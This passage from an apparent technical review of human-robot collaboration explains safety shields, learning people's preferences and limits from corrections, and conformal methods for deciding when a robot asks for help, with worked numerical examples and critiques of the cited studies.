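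For tests with people, the researchers added a shield that limits the kinetic energy of the gripper:

½mv² ≤ 0.30 joules

With an assumed mass of 0.93 kg, the speed limit is 0.80 metres per second. If the policy commands a higher speed, the shield reduces it but keeps the direction, which is a form of projection. Twelve participants each did 30 handovers, using five objects in two positions. The force on the palm stayed below 10 newtons in all 360 handovers and below 7 newtons in 95% of them.

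Those contacts were gentle, but the experiment doesn't establish how much the shield contributed, because nobody tested the policy on people without it. The participants also helped, since the researchers had told them to be cautious and some moved their hands slightly to complete the pickup. In 30 separate accuracy tests, the gripper came within a centimetre of its target only half the time, partly because the shield suppressed small corrections near the end.

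The claim that the energy limit guarantees less than 50 newtons is less well supported than the measurements. In the spring model that engineers use for contact limits, 0.30 joules produces 50 newtons only if the stiffness is about 4.2 newtons per millimetre. At 25 newtons per millimetre, the same energy would produce about 122 newtons if the hand could not recoil. The guarantee also depends on the assumed mass. If the effective mass were 2 kg, an arm moving at the permitted speed would carry 0.64 joules, more than twice the limit. The shield has one practical advantage over SaRA because it works without tracking the person's position, but its speed limit applies even when the room is empty.

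### What the proofs assume

A shield's safety proof is about a model, so it guarantees the person's safety only where the model is right. SaRA's model requires the position of every relevant part of the person's body, with a known maximum error and delay. Thumm and colleagues used a motion-tracking system in their experiments, and they write that laser scanners or depth cameras would also work. These positions are hard to measure in a busy workshop, where shelves and other people can hide someone from the sensors. The 2023 navigation experiments avoided the problem by giving the shield the exact position of every obstacle, including those the policy's own sensor could not detect. Without that information, the shield would have had to treat hidden areas as possibly occupied and stop the robot more often. If a neural network does the tracking, somebody also has to establish its maximum error,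 which requires verifying a learned system, the problem the shield was meant to avoid.

The limit on human speed is a convention, and a person's hand can move faster. The 2022 shield assumed 2 metres per second and the 2024 version 1.6, although both cite the same standard. In the example above, using 2 metres per second instead of 1.6 increases the required gap from 0.89 to 1.05 metres. Suppose the shield assumes 1.6 metres per second and allows a gap of 0.89 metres, but the person grabs for something at 3 metres per second. The hand meets the robot arm after about 0.23 seconds, while the arm is still moving at nearly 0.6 metres per second. The contact version also assumes that the person does not actively move into the robot arm, so it does not cover someone who trips and falls against the arm.

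The model of the robot can also be wrong. The original shield assumed that the arm followed its planned path exactly, and the later version allows for a limited error. If an unplanned heavy load lengthens the braking time from 0.3 to 0.45 seconds, the arm in the example needs 1.2 metres of separation, and a shield still using the old braking time would let it come 0.3 metres too close. In such a case, the policy has taken the robot outside the conditions under which the safety proof holds.

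Tools cause a similar problem. Thumm and colleagues cite evidence that the ISO limits are too high to prevent skin damage when a sharp edge traps part of the body. They also criticise a simplified rule that treats any contact below 0.25 metres per second as safe, because the rule covers only blunt shapes and fails for heavy robots. Their framework can use a lower energy limit for a sharp part, but somebody has to tell the program that the gripper is holding a blade, and the capsules around the arm must include the blade too.

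The safety guarantee depends almost entirely on a stopped robot being safe. That is false for a humanoid that needs power to balance, and it can be false for an ordinary arm. The 2024 shield limits the first impact, but if the arm has trapped a hand, a separate system has to release the pressure. An arm that freezes while holding one end of a heavy plank leaves its partner to work out what to do next. The test also doesn't cover harms that involve no collision, such as scalding someone with hot tea.

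### Shields that relax as they learn

Engineers usually handle uncertainty by assuming the worst, which costs productivity. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, show how a shield can begin with pessimistic assumptions and relax them as measurements come in. One of their examples is a train that must stop before a certain point. Its actual acceleration a depends on the commanded acceleration u:

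a = θu + φ

θ and φ are unknown at first, so the program bases its speed limit on the weakest braking consistent with the measurements so far, and raises the limit as the range of possible values narrows. A safety condition may use these estimates only if better information never turns a safe state into an unsafe one. Because the measurements contain random error, the guarantee holds with high probability, not certainty.

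The idea could help an arm that brakes harder than its makers assumed. An arm moving at 1 metre per second with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds needs a gap of 1.31 metres if it is assumed to brake at only 2 metres per second squared. If measurements show that it always brakes at 4 or more, the gap falls to 0.79 metres. The program would have to discard that estimate whenever the arm picked up a heavier load.

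Applying the same approach to the person would be dangerous. Repeated measurements can establish a robot arm's braking strength, but not the top speed of a fitter's hand, because the fitter rarely has reason to move that fast. Someone who has worked slowly beside the arm for a month can still grab at a falling screwdriver, so that month does not justify assuming a lower top speed.

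## How does a robot learn what people want and what they count as safe?

A shield can enforce a limit only if somebody has specified it. Standards give figures for force and speed, but they can't specify how high a particular person wants a coffee cup carried, or how close an arm can pass to their face before they object. The robot has to learn these things from what people do.

Researchers usually write the unknown part as θ (theta), a list of numbers that determines the reward function. For a robot carrying a cup, one number might set the importance of height above the table and another the importance of speed. The person knows θ, at least well enough to object when the robot gets it wrong, and the robot has to estimate it from the person's behaviour.

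### One reward for two players

Inverse reinforcement learning uses a record of someone's behaviour to find a reward function that the behaviour would maximise. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify two flaws in using it to align a robot with a person. The first is easy to fix. A robot that adopts the reward of someone who wants coffee in the morning will try to get coffee for itself, when it should try to get coffee for that person. The second, which is harder to fix, is the assumption that people act as efficiently as they would if no robot were there. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible never shows the robot where the spare supplies are, or what to do if the pot stays on the hotplate too long.

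Their alternative is a game between a person H and a robot R:

(S, {A_H, A_R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ)

S is the set of states, A_H and A_R are the sets of actions available to the person and the robot, and T gives the probability of the next state given the current state and both actions. Θ is the set of possible values of θ. The reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) depends on the state, both actions and θ. P₀ is the joint probability distribution of the starting state and θ, and γ is the discount factor. Both players know P₀, but only the person sees θ. At every step, both act, see each other's action and receive the same reward.

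Sharing the reward gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without a separate rule requiring it. In one example from the paper, the two make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The person first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. A person who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that saw two staples would conclude that the person preferred staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person gives up 0.02 and makes one of each, the robot can make 50 of each, worth 50. In the best pair of strategies, the person makes one of each whenever θ lies between about 0.45 and 0.55. Even a robot that didn't know the person was teaching would make 50 of each, because it would conclude from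 the person's choice that θ was exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested whether a robot learns more from demonstrations designed to be informative. In their simulation, a person steered the robot around a grid where some places were worth more than others. When the simulated person only tried to collect reward, they went straight to the best place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. The informative demonstrations also visited other valuable places. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot estimated the rewards more accurately and behaved better after the informative demonstrations.

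The theory calculates the best pair of strategies as if the person and the robot could agree on them beforehand, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit is infeasible. It also treats θ as fixed, so it doesn't account for a person whose feelings about the robot change after a month beside it.

### Allowing for mistakes

A robot that treats every human choice as the best possible one will draw wrong conclusions from slips. In the usual noisy-choice model, people choose better actions with exponentially higher probability:

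P(a | θ) ∝ exp(β × Q(a; θ))

Q(a; θ) is the value of action a to a person with parameters θ, counting both the immediate reward and the reward expected later. The rationality coefficient β sets how consistently people choose well. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always take the best action.

In an invented example, a robot shows someone two paths for carrying a cup, a low one and a quicker high one. The robot assigns equal probability to this person caring mainly about height and caring mainly about speed. For someone who cares about height, the low path is worth 2 units more, so with β = 1 they choose it 88% of the time. For someone who cares about speed, the high path is worth 1 unit more, so they choose the low one 27% of the time. If the person picks the low path, Bayes' rule raises the probability that they care about height from 50% to 77%, and a second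 such choice raises it to 91%. If the robot assumed the person's choices were erratic, with β = 0.1, the first choice would raise the probability only to 54%.

A robot also does worse when it expects too much consistency from its teacher. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot did best when it expected a moderately consistent teacher. If it expected a perfect one, many values of θ predicted the same behaviour, so the robot could not tell those values apart.

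The robot can learn faster by choosing which options to show people. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) has the robot draw several plausible sets of preferences from its current estimate and plan the best path for each. The robot then asks a person to compare the two paths that should reduce its uncertainty most. The method also varies the imagined surroundings, for example by turning grass into gravel on a delivery robot's map, because two sets of preferences may lead to the same path in one place and different paths in another. In simulations and a user study, it learned people's preferences more accurately and from fewer comparisons than earlier methods.

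### What a push on the arm can teach

People beside a robot can correct it more directly, by pushing it. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, describe a robot that carries a mug high above a table. A person pushes the arm down because the mug would break if it fell. A conventional controller gives way to the push but returns to its old path once the person lets go, so the person has to keep pushing. Bajcsy and colleagues instead treat the push as evidence that the robot has the wrong objective.

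Their program first turns the push into a path. It bends the rest of the planned movement smoothly in the direction of the force, and assumes that the person wanted the result. It then compares the two paths by their features, which are measurable properties such as height or distance from the person, and changes the weight of each feature:

θ_new = θ_old + α × (Φ(intended path) − Φ(planned path))

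Φ is the total of each feature along a path, and α sets how fast the robot learns. Bajcsy and colleagues derive this rule from the noisy-choice model, using approximations that make it quick enough to use during the movement. The robot then replans with the new weights and finishes the task.

To see one update in numbers, suppose the robot scores a path by

−(h − 0.6)² + θ × h

where h is the average height of the cup in metres over the rest of the path. The first part, which stays fixed, reflects a built-in preference for 60 centimetres, perhaps because that is easiest for the joints. The weight θ starts at 0, and the best height is always 0.6 + θ/2.

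Suppose someone pushes the cup down, and the program estimates that they wanted it at 0.4 metres. With α = 1, θ changes by 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the best height falls from 0.6 to 0.5 metres. A second push towards 0.4 metres changes θ by −0.1 and lowers the best height to 0.45 metres. With α = 2, a single push would have lowered it to 0.4 metres. But if the person had pushed too hard and the program had estimated 0.2 metres, the same setting would have lowered it to 0.2 metres. The result also depends on a scaling factor, set by the engineers, that converts force into distance.

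In a user study, people pushed a robot arm to correct it as it carried a cup. The arm had to keep the cup upright, carry it close to the table or keep it away from a laptop, and it began each task with the wrong objective. Participants spent less effort and less time pushing when the arm learned from their corrections than when it returned to its original path. The researchers chose the correct behaviour themselves and showed it to participants so that they could measure the results against it. The study therefore shows that an arm can learn an assigned goal from pushes, but not that it can discover what someone privately wants. The method also treats every push as deliberate, so a person who stumbles against the arm changes its objective too.

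### Learning the limit itself

A weight on height makes the robot favor lower movements but sets no maximum height. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a way for the robot to learn such a limit. In model predictive control (MPC), the robot plans a short stretch of movement, carries out the first step and then plans again. Every plan must satisfy g_θ(plan) ≤ 0, where g_θ is a sum of features with unknown weights θ. A person watches and nudges the robot when its movement looks unsafe. The method uses only the direction of the nudge, so pushing too hard does not distort what the robot learns.

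Each nudge rules out some hypotheses (possible values of θ). In a simplified case, the only unknown is how far the robot's arm must stay from someone's face, which could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8 metres. The robot guesses the middle value, 0.5, and its planner adds a margin, so the arm passes at 0.6 metres. The person nudges it further away, which means the guess was too small, so the robot discards every value below 0.5. Xie and colleagues also assume that people step in before the robot has broken their limit, so the robot discards every value above 0.6 as well. The next guess is 0.55.

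With several unknowns, the hypotheses fill a box with one dimension for each, and every nudge slices off part of it. One of the cuts always passes through the current guess. The robot therefore guesses the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining space, because a cut through that point removes at least a fraction 1/r of the volume, where r is the number of unknowns. This gives an upper bound on the corrections needed:

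K = ln(τ_r ρʳ / V₀) / ln(1 − 1/r), rounded up

V₀ is the volume of the original box, and τ_r is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in r dimensions. The values that would satisfy the person must include a ball of radius at least ρ, so ρ describes how precise the answer must be.

For a simulated pendulum with two unknowns, a box 8 units wide and ρ = 0.02, the formula gives a bound of 16 corrections. Xie and colleagues report about 17, apparently because they left out τ_r. The method needed about 12 corrections on average, while an adapted method that also used the size of each correction needed about 240. The bound rises steeply with the number of unknowns, reaching 560 for ten unknowns at the same width and precision.

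The bound holds only if the initial range of hypotheses includes the right answer. If it does not, the guesses move towards the edge of the range, and the program can report that its hypotheses are probably wrong. In a pendulum test where the right answer was outside the range, the program stopped after seven corrections. The rule that Bajcsy and colleagues use for pushes gives no such warning.

Fifteen university students and other participants at Arizona State University tried the method. In two simulated games, they used a keyboard to teach a drone to fly through a gate and a robot arm to reach through a slot. They then taught a real arm to pour water into a sink while moving past it.

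| Task | Trials per person | Success rate | Corrections in successful trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone through a gate | 10 | 89% | 15.7 |
| Simulated arm through a slot | 10 | 89% | 16.5 |
| Real arm pouring water | 5 | 84% | 6.9 |

Participants needed few corrections, even though they were new to the system. But a pouring trial counted as a success if more than 50 grams of water reached the sink once the participant was satisfied with the movement, so the 84% success rate measures how often the robot completed the task, not how reliably it kept to a limit.

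Wrong nudges caused most of the failures. The robot never reconsiders a hypothesis it has discarded, so one early mistake can permanently rule out the right answer. A late nudge can do the same. If the person in the example wanted 0.7 metres but reacted only when the arm was at 0.6, the robot would discard 0.7 along with everything above 0.6. Xie and colleagues suggest loosening the cuts or filtering out mistaken corrections, but had not yet tested either.

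The robot also learned limits only where people had corrected it. In the drone game, all the targets were higher than the gate, so participants mostly corrected the drone near the top edge. The learned boundary was accurate there but wrong near the bottom. Xie and colleagues say a drone sent to a lower target would fail.

### Explaining the estimate to the person

In all these methods, people correct a robot without seeing what it has concluded about them. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) tested what happens when the robot tells them. In the study's computer game, three robot scouts crossed an unknown map of 20 by 20 tiles for a human commander. The scouts' four goals were to save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore and collect resources. The commander received percentages for how much each goal mattered. The scouts could not see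 these and began by assuming 25% for each.

In each round, the three scouts each proposed a route, and the commander accepted or rejected each one. The scouts gave more weight to goals that the accepted routes would serve, as in the noisy-choice model. They also assumed that the commander was trying to teach them, so they looked for percentages that would make this combination of answers a better lesson than the other seven possible combinations.

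The scouts always proposed the route they currently estimated to be best. Proposing the most informative route, as in *CRED*, might have taught them more, but Yuan and colleagues feared that such uncertain proposals would make the scouts look unreliable and hide what they had learned so far.

The researchers analysed data from 135 students in three groups of 45. One group saw only the proposals. Another also saw a sentence on the main benefit of each route, and the third saw a fuller explanation that included the drawbacks and how the scouts' estimates were changing. They measured success by the rank correlation between the scouts' estimates and the true values, which is 1 when both rank the goals identically and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The correlation was 0.2 without explanations, 0.4 with brief ones and 0.5 with full ones. The difference between brief and full explanations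 was not significant.

Explanations therefore helped the scouts learn, presumably because people who knew what the scouts had misunderstood could give more useful answers. Still, if there are no ties, a correlation of 0.5 means that about a quarter of the six possible pairs of the four goals were in the wrong order.

Full explanations had a clearer advantage in helping people estimate what the scouts believed. The people who received them did this best, while those who saw only proposals did not improve during the game. But games with full explanations took longer, averaging 32 minutes compared with 21 without explanations, and a worker on an assembly line might not have the extra time.

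Yuan and colleagues assigned participants their values, as in the study by Bajcsy and colleagues. The scouts were also certain to reach their destination and unlikely to make a catastrophic mistake. Yuan and colleagues left the effect of alignment on team performance to future work, so the experiment supports explanation as a way to learn priorities but gives no evidence that explanation prevents harm.

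### When the teacher has to guess what the robot believes

A good teacher chooses examples according to what the pupil has already understood. Earlier versions of the cooperative game that modelled such teaching assumed that the person could read the robot's belief about θ directly. *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, AAAI 2026) drops this assumption, so the simulated person has to estimate the robot's belief from the robot's actions.

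The estimate comes from a particle filter, which keeps many guesses and favours those that fit the evidence. Each of the 100 particles is one possible state of the robot's belief. After every step, the program updates each particle as the robot would update its own belief, and gives more weight to those that predicted what the robot just did. It then copies the particles with high weights and drops those with low ones. The person uses the resulting estimate to judge what each action would teach the robot, and chooses actions by the noisy-choice model.

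Li and colleagues compared their method with three earlier ones in two toy worlds. In one, a robot and a person picked ingredients for a dish that only the person knew, and in the other they moved around a grid to collect rewards. With the new method, the robot learned the person's preferences more accurately and earned the most reward in the two larger versions of the cooking task. The paper shows these gains in charts but gives no numbers in the text. The person was simulated and took the robot's actions into account with some methods but not others, so some of the gain may come from a better simulated teacher.

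Another experiment by Li and colleagues is more informative because it tests separately whether the person learns what the robot believes and whether the robot learns what the person wants. When the person chose almost at random (β = 0.5), neither learned. At higher values of β, the person chose the best action more often, and their estimate came to match the robot's belief sooner, after about 260 steps at β = 1, 140 at β = 5 and 80 at β = 10. Yet the robot learned the person's preferences less well at β = 10 than at β = 5. Li and colleagues suggest that people who almost always take the best action give the robot fewer instructive signals.

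Even 80 steps is a long time to spend guessing what a robot believes about a recipe. Participants in the scout game needed only about 16 rounds of proposals, because explanations gave them some of this information directly. The tasks differ too much for a fair comparison, but starting with explanations seems better when the robot can give them.

### Preferences that the robot cannot represent

All four approaches choose among possibilities that somebody has supplied. Bajcsy and colleagues assume the relevant features are given, and the scouts knew in advance that there were four goals. If something a person cares about is missing from those possibilities, more feedback can make the robot confident in a wrong conclusion about what that person wants.

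Suppose a robot considers only whether someone wants a cup carried high or low, but the person wants it kept away from a laptop and pushes it down and to one side. If each push fits "low" better than "high" by one unit of reward, with β = 1, the odds in favour of "low" grow by a factor of 2.7 each time. If the odds start even, they reach 148 to 1 after five pushes. The robot is almost certain that the person wants the cup low, and will carry it low over the laptop. Because the robot only compares the two hypotheses, its confidence cannot reveal that both are wrong.

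Xie and colleagues' edge test catches some of these errors, but in their demonstration the robot had the right features and only the range of weights was wrong. They recommend starting with a few features and adding more until the person is satisfied. This works for faults that people notice during training, but not for a feature that starts to matter only after training, such as when someone later puts a laptop on the table.

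According to *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), a robot that learns from several kinds of feedback needs either prior information about the tasks people have in mind or reinforcement learning to find the best movement. Prior information limits the robot to tasks its designers anticipated, while using reinforcement learning near a person brings back the problem of exploring safely.

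### When people disagree

The cooperative game includes only one person, but workplaces usually have several. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a version in which the robot serves a group with competing objectives, but only as an interesting extension. In an example from Xie and colleagues, some diners feel secure with a robot waiter a foot or two away, while others want it to stay farther back.

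The methods in this section handle such disagreement badly, because each would treat the group as one inconsistent person. In the example of the arm passing someone's face, one worker might push the arm farther away when it is 0.5 metres from the face, and another might push it closer. The hypothesis-cutting method would discard the values below 0.5 after the first push and those above after the second, leaving nothing. The rule for learning from pushes adds up all the corrections, so whoever pushes most often or hardest gets most of what they want. A visitor who never touches the robot has no influence on it, even if it passes very close to them.

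People who want different things from a shared robot also lose their reason to teach it honestly. In the two-player game, the person and the robot receive the same reward, so misleading the robot would only hurt the person who did it. Suppose instead that one worker wants a shared robot to carry parts at 40 centimetres and another wants 60, and the robot takes the average of the heights they push it to. If both are honest, it settles on 50. If the first worker pushes it to 20, the average becomes 40, which is what that worker wanted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the group version of their game to mechanism design, in which economists study rules that discourage this kind of exaggeration.

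Keeping a separate estimate for each person avoids much of the conflict when the robot serves one person at a time and can recognise them. It does not help when two people hold the same plank or stand on either side of the same robot arm. For distances and speeds that people see as a safety matter, the robot can follow whoever is more cautious, though this reduces productivity somewhat. For matters of taste, such as which side a tool should come from, no option is more cautious than another, so someone with authority over the workplace has to decide whose wishes count.

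### A preference can give way, but a limit cannot

A learned preference is one weight among several in the robot's score, so a large enough benefit elsewhere will outweigh it. In the cup example, after the robot has learned to carry the cup at 0.4 metres, going back up to 0.6 lowers its score by only 0.04. If the designers also add 0.05 to the score for each second saved, and the higher path saves a second, the robot will take the higher path. That is reasonable if the person merely dislikes seeing the cup so high. But if they pushed it down because a fall from that height would shatter it, they meant to set a limit, and the robot has learned only a penalty that other rewards can outweigh.

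A robot should also handle uncertainty about preferences differently from uncertainty about safety limits. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot acting alone after the lesson should maximise reward for the average θ in its belief. Averaging suits preferences because small errors in either direction usually do little harm. But if the robot thinks someone's minimum distance is equally likely to be 30, 50 or 70 centimetres, passing at the average of 50 gives it a one in three chance of breaking the limit. It should stay at least 70 centimetres away until it learns more.

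Safe MPC Alignment does not follow this cautious rule while it learns a limit. It guesses from the centre of the remaining hypotheses because correcting a central guess rules out a large share of them. In the example with the face, the robot guessed 0.5 metres and passed at 0.6, although the true limit could have been as high as 0.8. A robot that started from 0.8 would respect every hypothesis but might learn much more slowly, since a nudge could then rule out only a small share of them. The method bounds the number of corrections, but not the number of times the robot breaks the limit before it has learned it. Xie and colleagues therefore include an emergency stop, and they kept the nozzle sealed during the pouring lessons.

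People can also be wrong about danger. Their corrections show the robot what they count as safe, but someone who has worked beside an arm for a year may let it pass closer than the contact limits allow. If that person nudged the arm towards themselves, the robot would learn that its limit was too strict. Learned limits therefore need the same rule as learned preferences, which is that they may tighten the physical limits but never loosen them.

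## When should the robot ask for help, and when will people step in?

A robot can learn preferences and limits from people only if somebody notices its mistakes and corrects them. This takes that person's time, and some of their corrections are wrong, so a sensible rule for when the robot should ask for help has to allow for both.

Suppose a robot that fetches parts has a 10% chance of picking the wrong one, which wastes 60 seconds of a fitter's time. Acting without asking wastes 6 seconds on average. A question takes the fitter 5 seconds, and they answer wrongly 4% of the time, so asking loses 7.4 seconds on average and the robot should go ahead. If a wrong part would ruin ten minutes' work, acting loses 60 seconds on average and asking loses 29, so the robot should ask. But this calculation depends on the 10% estimate being accurate, and the large language models that many robots use for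 planning often give wrong answers with high confidence.

### Turning confidence into a rule for asking

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) sets the threshold for asking with conformal prediction, a statistical method that checks a model's confidence against its past performance. The robot receives instructions in ordinary language, such as "place the bowl in the microwave". If there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter, choosing the metal one could start a fire. A language model proposes four possible next steps, the program adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each of the five a probability. The robot keeps every option whose probability reaches the threshold. If exactly one remains, it acts. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose.

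The threshold comes from a calibration set, a collection of earlier situations for which someone has recorded the right answer. In an invented example with nine of them, the model gave the right option these probabilities:

0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.80, 0.72, 0.65, 0.51, 0.34, 0.12

The designer chooses ε, the acceptable chance that the right option falls below the threshold. With N examples, the threshold is the value in this list at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. For ε = 0.2, that is the eighth value, 0.34.

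A fitter asks for "the screwdriver". If the model gives the flat-headed one 0.48 and the cross-headed one 0.37, both pass the threshold and the robot asks which one the fitter wants. If it gives them 0.70 and 0.20, only the flat-headed one passes and the robot hands it over. With ε = 0.1, the threshold would be 0.12 and the robot would ask in both cases.

The method works because a new request that resembles the old ones is equally likely to take any of the ten places in a ranking with the nine examples. The right option falls below the threshold only if the request takes one of the last two places, which happens 20% of the time. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. A poor model leaves more options above the threshold, so the robot asks more often. When Ren and colleagues tried GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last two options on the list, it still met the target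 of 85% correct plans but needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for their main model.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee covers the choice of the next step, but the robot can still fail to carry it out. In an office kitchen, Ren and colleagues tested a mobile robot that put things in drawers or sorted them into waste bins. When it could ask for help, it chose correctly in 87% of trials and completed the task in 76%. Without help, those figures were 62% and 51%. The questions were useful, but the robot asked them in two-thirds of trials.

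A robot needs more help with tasks that have several steps. A robot arm that sorted toy food according to someone's preferences completed 74% of its trials, against a target of 75%, but asked for help in 92% of them. To cover a whole sequence of steps, the researchers calibrated the threshold on the least confident step in each recorded sequence. With a simpler rule, which added up the model's probabilities until they passed a set total, the robot asked for help in every trial.

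A target of 85% also allows any 15% of plans to be wrong. If 5% of instructions involve blades, the robot could get all of them wrong and still meet the target, if it was right often enough on the rest. Designers who care more about some mistakes than others need a separate calibration set for the dangerous instructions, or a rule that the robot always asks about them.

The target also doesn't limit how often the robot is wrong when it doesn't ask. If several wrong options pass the threshold, the robot asks, and the person can see that none is right and stop it. But if only one option passes and it is wrong, the robot carries it out without asking. In the kitchen, the robot acted alone in about a third of trials, and 13% of all its plans were wrong. If all the wrong plans came from those trials, about 39% of the choices it made alone would have been wrong, and the guarantee would still hold.

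The size of the calibration set also matters. The 80% in the screwdriver example is an average over all the sets of nine the designer might have collected. For a particular set, there is about a 7% chance that the actual figure is below 60%. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and a stricter internal threshold to be 99% confident of reaching the target. Labelling the examples took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

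Finally, the guarantee holds only if people answer correctly and new situations come from the same distribution as the calibration set. The second condition will often fail when a robot learns beside people, because the work, the people and the robot's behaviour all change.

### Recalibrating while the robot works

Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, update the robot's uncertainty during the task, using whatever corrections it receives. The robot predicts its next movement and puts an interval around the prediction. When a person takes over or answers a request, the program checks whether the movement they chose falls inside the interval, and changes the interval's width q:

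q_new = q + (γ/p) × (err − α)

Here err is 1 if the person's movement was outside the interval and 0 if it was inside, α is the target miss rate, γ is the step size and p is the probability of getting a correction at that moment. With α = 0.1, γ = 1 centimetre and p = 0.2, a miss widens the interval by 4.5 centimetres and a hit narrows it by 0.5 centimetres. Dividing by p gives each correction more weight, to make up for the moments when nobody gave one. Once the interval is wider than a set limit, the robot asks for help.

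In a simulation, a robot carried a cup to a person's preferred location, and the preference changed after several episodes. With the new method, the share of time in which the robot received help rose at once from about 20% to 60%. With a common alternative, in which the robot asks for help when several trained copies of its policy disagree, the share stayed near 30%. All the copies had learned the old destination, so they could agree and still be wrong. The new method had little or no advantage when the preference stayed the same or when only the robot's starting position changed.

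Zhao and colleagues also tested a real arm that wiped a line off a whiteboard. It had learned from 50 demonstrations of a straight wipe before its teacher switched to a zigzag. The arm asked for more help after the switch and, once retrained, made clearer zigzags than arms using two of the other methods. We can learn little from this test about when people step in on their own, because the program prompted the teacher at random 20% of the time to imitate spontaneous corrections.

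The mathematical guarantee is also weak over short periods. With a constant step size, the actual and intended rates of misses after T steps differ by at most (B/γ + 1/p)/T, where B is the largest possible error. If B is 20 centimetres and the other values are as above, the limit is 25/T. After 100 steps, the maximum length of a simulated run, the formula would allow misses 35% of the time instead of 10%. The program also resets the interval at the start of every episode, so the limit does not tighten across episodes. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments are finite and rely on the experiments to support their method.

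The rule responds the same way whether a teacher has changed their mind or is making mistakes. If a tired worker corrects the robot erratically, the interval widens and the robot asks that worker more questions.

### Why people take over

Michelle Zhao, who led that work at Carnegie Mellon University, makes it part of a wider argument in her dissertation, *Integrating Learning and Collaboration for Human-Robot Alignment* (2026). She objects that current methods expect people to supervise constantly and to understand exactly where the robot has gone wrong, which may exhaust or confuse them even if the robot eventually learns what they want. She proposes that the robot help by estimating its own uncertainty, communicating it, and choosing when to use people's time.

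Her last study complicates that proposal because it found that a robot's uncertainty and people's judgement that someone needs to intervene are "only partially aligned". The abstract doesn't give the size of the mismatch, but it concludes that developers should calibrate requests for help to people's preferences as well as to the robot's uncertainty.

Part of the reason may be that people respond to what they can see. *Q-OIL* (2026) asked eight people experienced in remote control to supervise a simulated robot, and recorded about 2,000 attempts at three tasks. People tended to take over when the robot stopped making progress. A robot can stall without being uncertain, for example if it confidently repeats a grasp that doesn't work. It can also be uncertain while moving smoothly, and then people are unlikely to take over.

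This habit matters for safety because a dangerous movement often looks like progress. For example, an arm can swing a heavy part quickly past someone's head without stalling. If its policy is also confident, the robot won't ask for help and the supervisor will see no reason to step in. The participants in *Q-OIL* were looking for failure and slow progress, so the study doesn't show how well people spot danger.

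The paper does measure how often people's help is wrong. The researchers used a fully trained policy to assign a value to each correction and to what the robot was about to do. The person's action was better in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, which at the low end is little better than chance. The researchers therefore treat corrections as soft guidance that the robot can outgrow. That suits learning a task, but when someone pulls the robot's arm away from their face, the robot shouldn't weigh the correction against its own estimate of the best route.

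Several groups have tried to make requests for help more selective:

- *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) distinguishes a question from a takeover. The robot requests a takeover only when its policy can't produce any movement that suits the task. When it had to pick up and place a cup, people's help took up 6% of the steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and decided when to intervene, and 16% when disagreement between copies of the policy triggered the request. The researchers counted a question as a single step, which favours their method, but they also left out the time people spent watching, which favours the method that relied on it.
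- Cai, Peng and Zhou, in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, report a 40% improvement in the cost of takeovers and in learning efficiency over a method based on uncertainty.
- *A Human-in-the-Loop Confidence-Aware Failure Recovery Framework* (2026) concerns caregiving robots. It estimates separately how uncertain the robot's perception, planning and control are, because each may need a different kind of help, and combines these estimates with a model of what the help costs the person.

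*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) criticises earlier work for assuming that human input is equally useful in every situation. A fitter may know which bolt comes next but have no better idea than the robot how to free a jammed gripper. The robot may then gain nothing by asking about the gripper, even if it is very uncertain. To predict whether asking will help, it needs a model of the person's competence as well as its own, and few systems have one. The review *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) found that only 10 of 50 studies modelled uncertainty about the person, mostly through coarse traits or questionnaires.

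### Feedback that people volunteer

Robots can also collect people's opinions on a schedule. Coroiu and colleagues tested this in the virtual workshop described earlier. Of the 44 participants, 23 could open a panel and rate the robot's distance whenever they liked. The other 21 saw the panel after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt.

People who chose when to give feedback gave fewer ratings, 5.24 on average compared with 9.22, but their ratings were more strongly related to how safe they reported feeling in a questionnaire after the session. The estimated difference in the strength of this relationship was 1.0, with a 95% credible interval from 0.13 to 1.9, meaning that, given the model and the data, there is a 95% probability that the true difference lies in that range. The direction of the difference is therefore fairly well supported, but its size is uncertain. Volunteered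 ratings may also have tracked how close the robot came to colliding with the participant, but the interval for that effect just included zero.

Prompted ratings were 93% positive and volunteered ratings were 78% positive. Coroiu and colleagues suggest that people answered a prompt by thinking of the last few seconds, and so left out an earlier moment when the robot had come too close. They also point to two design flaws. The prompt appeared just as a delivery finished, which may have put people in a good mood, and its wording may have discouraged complaints. Either flaw could explain part of the difference, because ratings that are nearly all positive vary too little to track anything closely.

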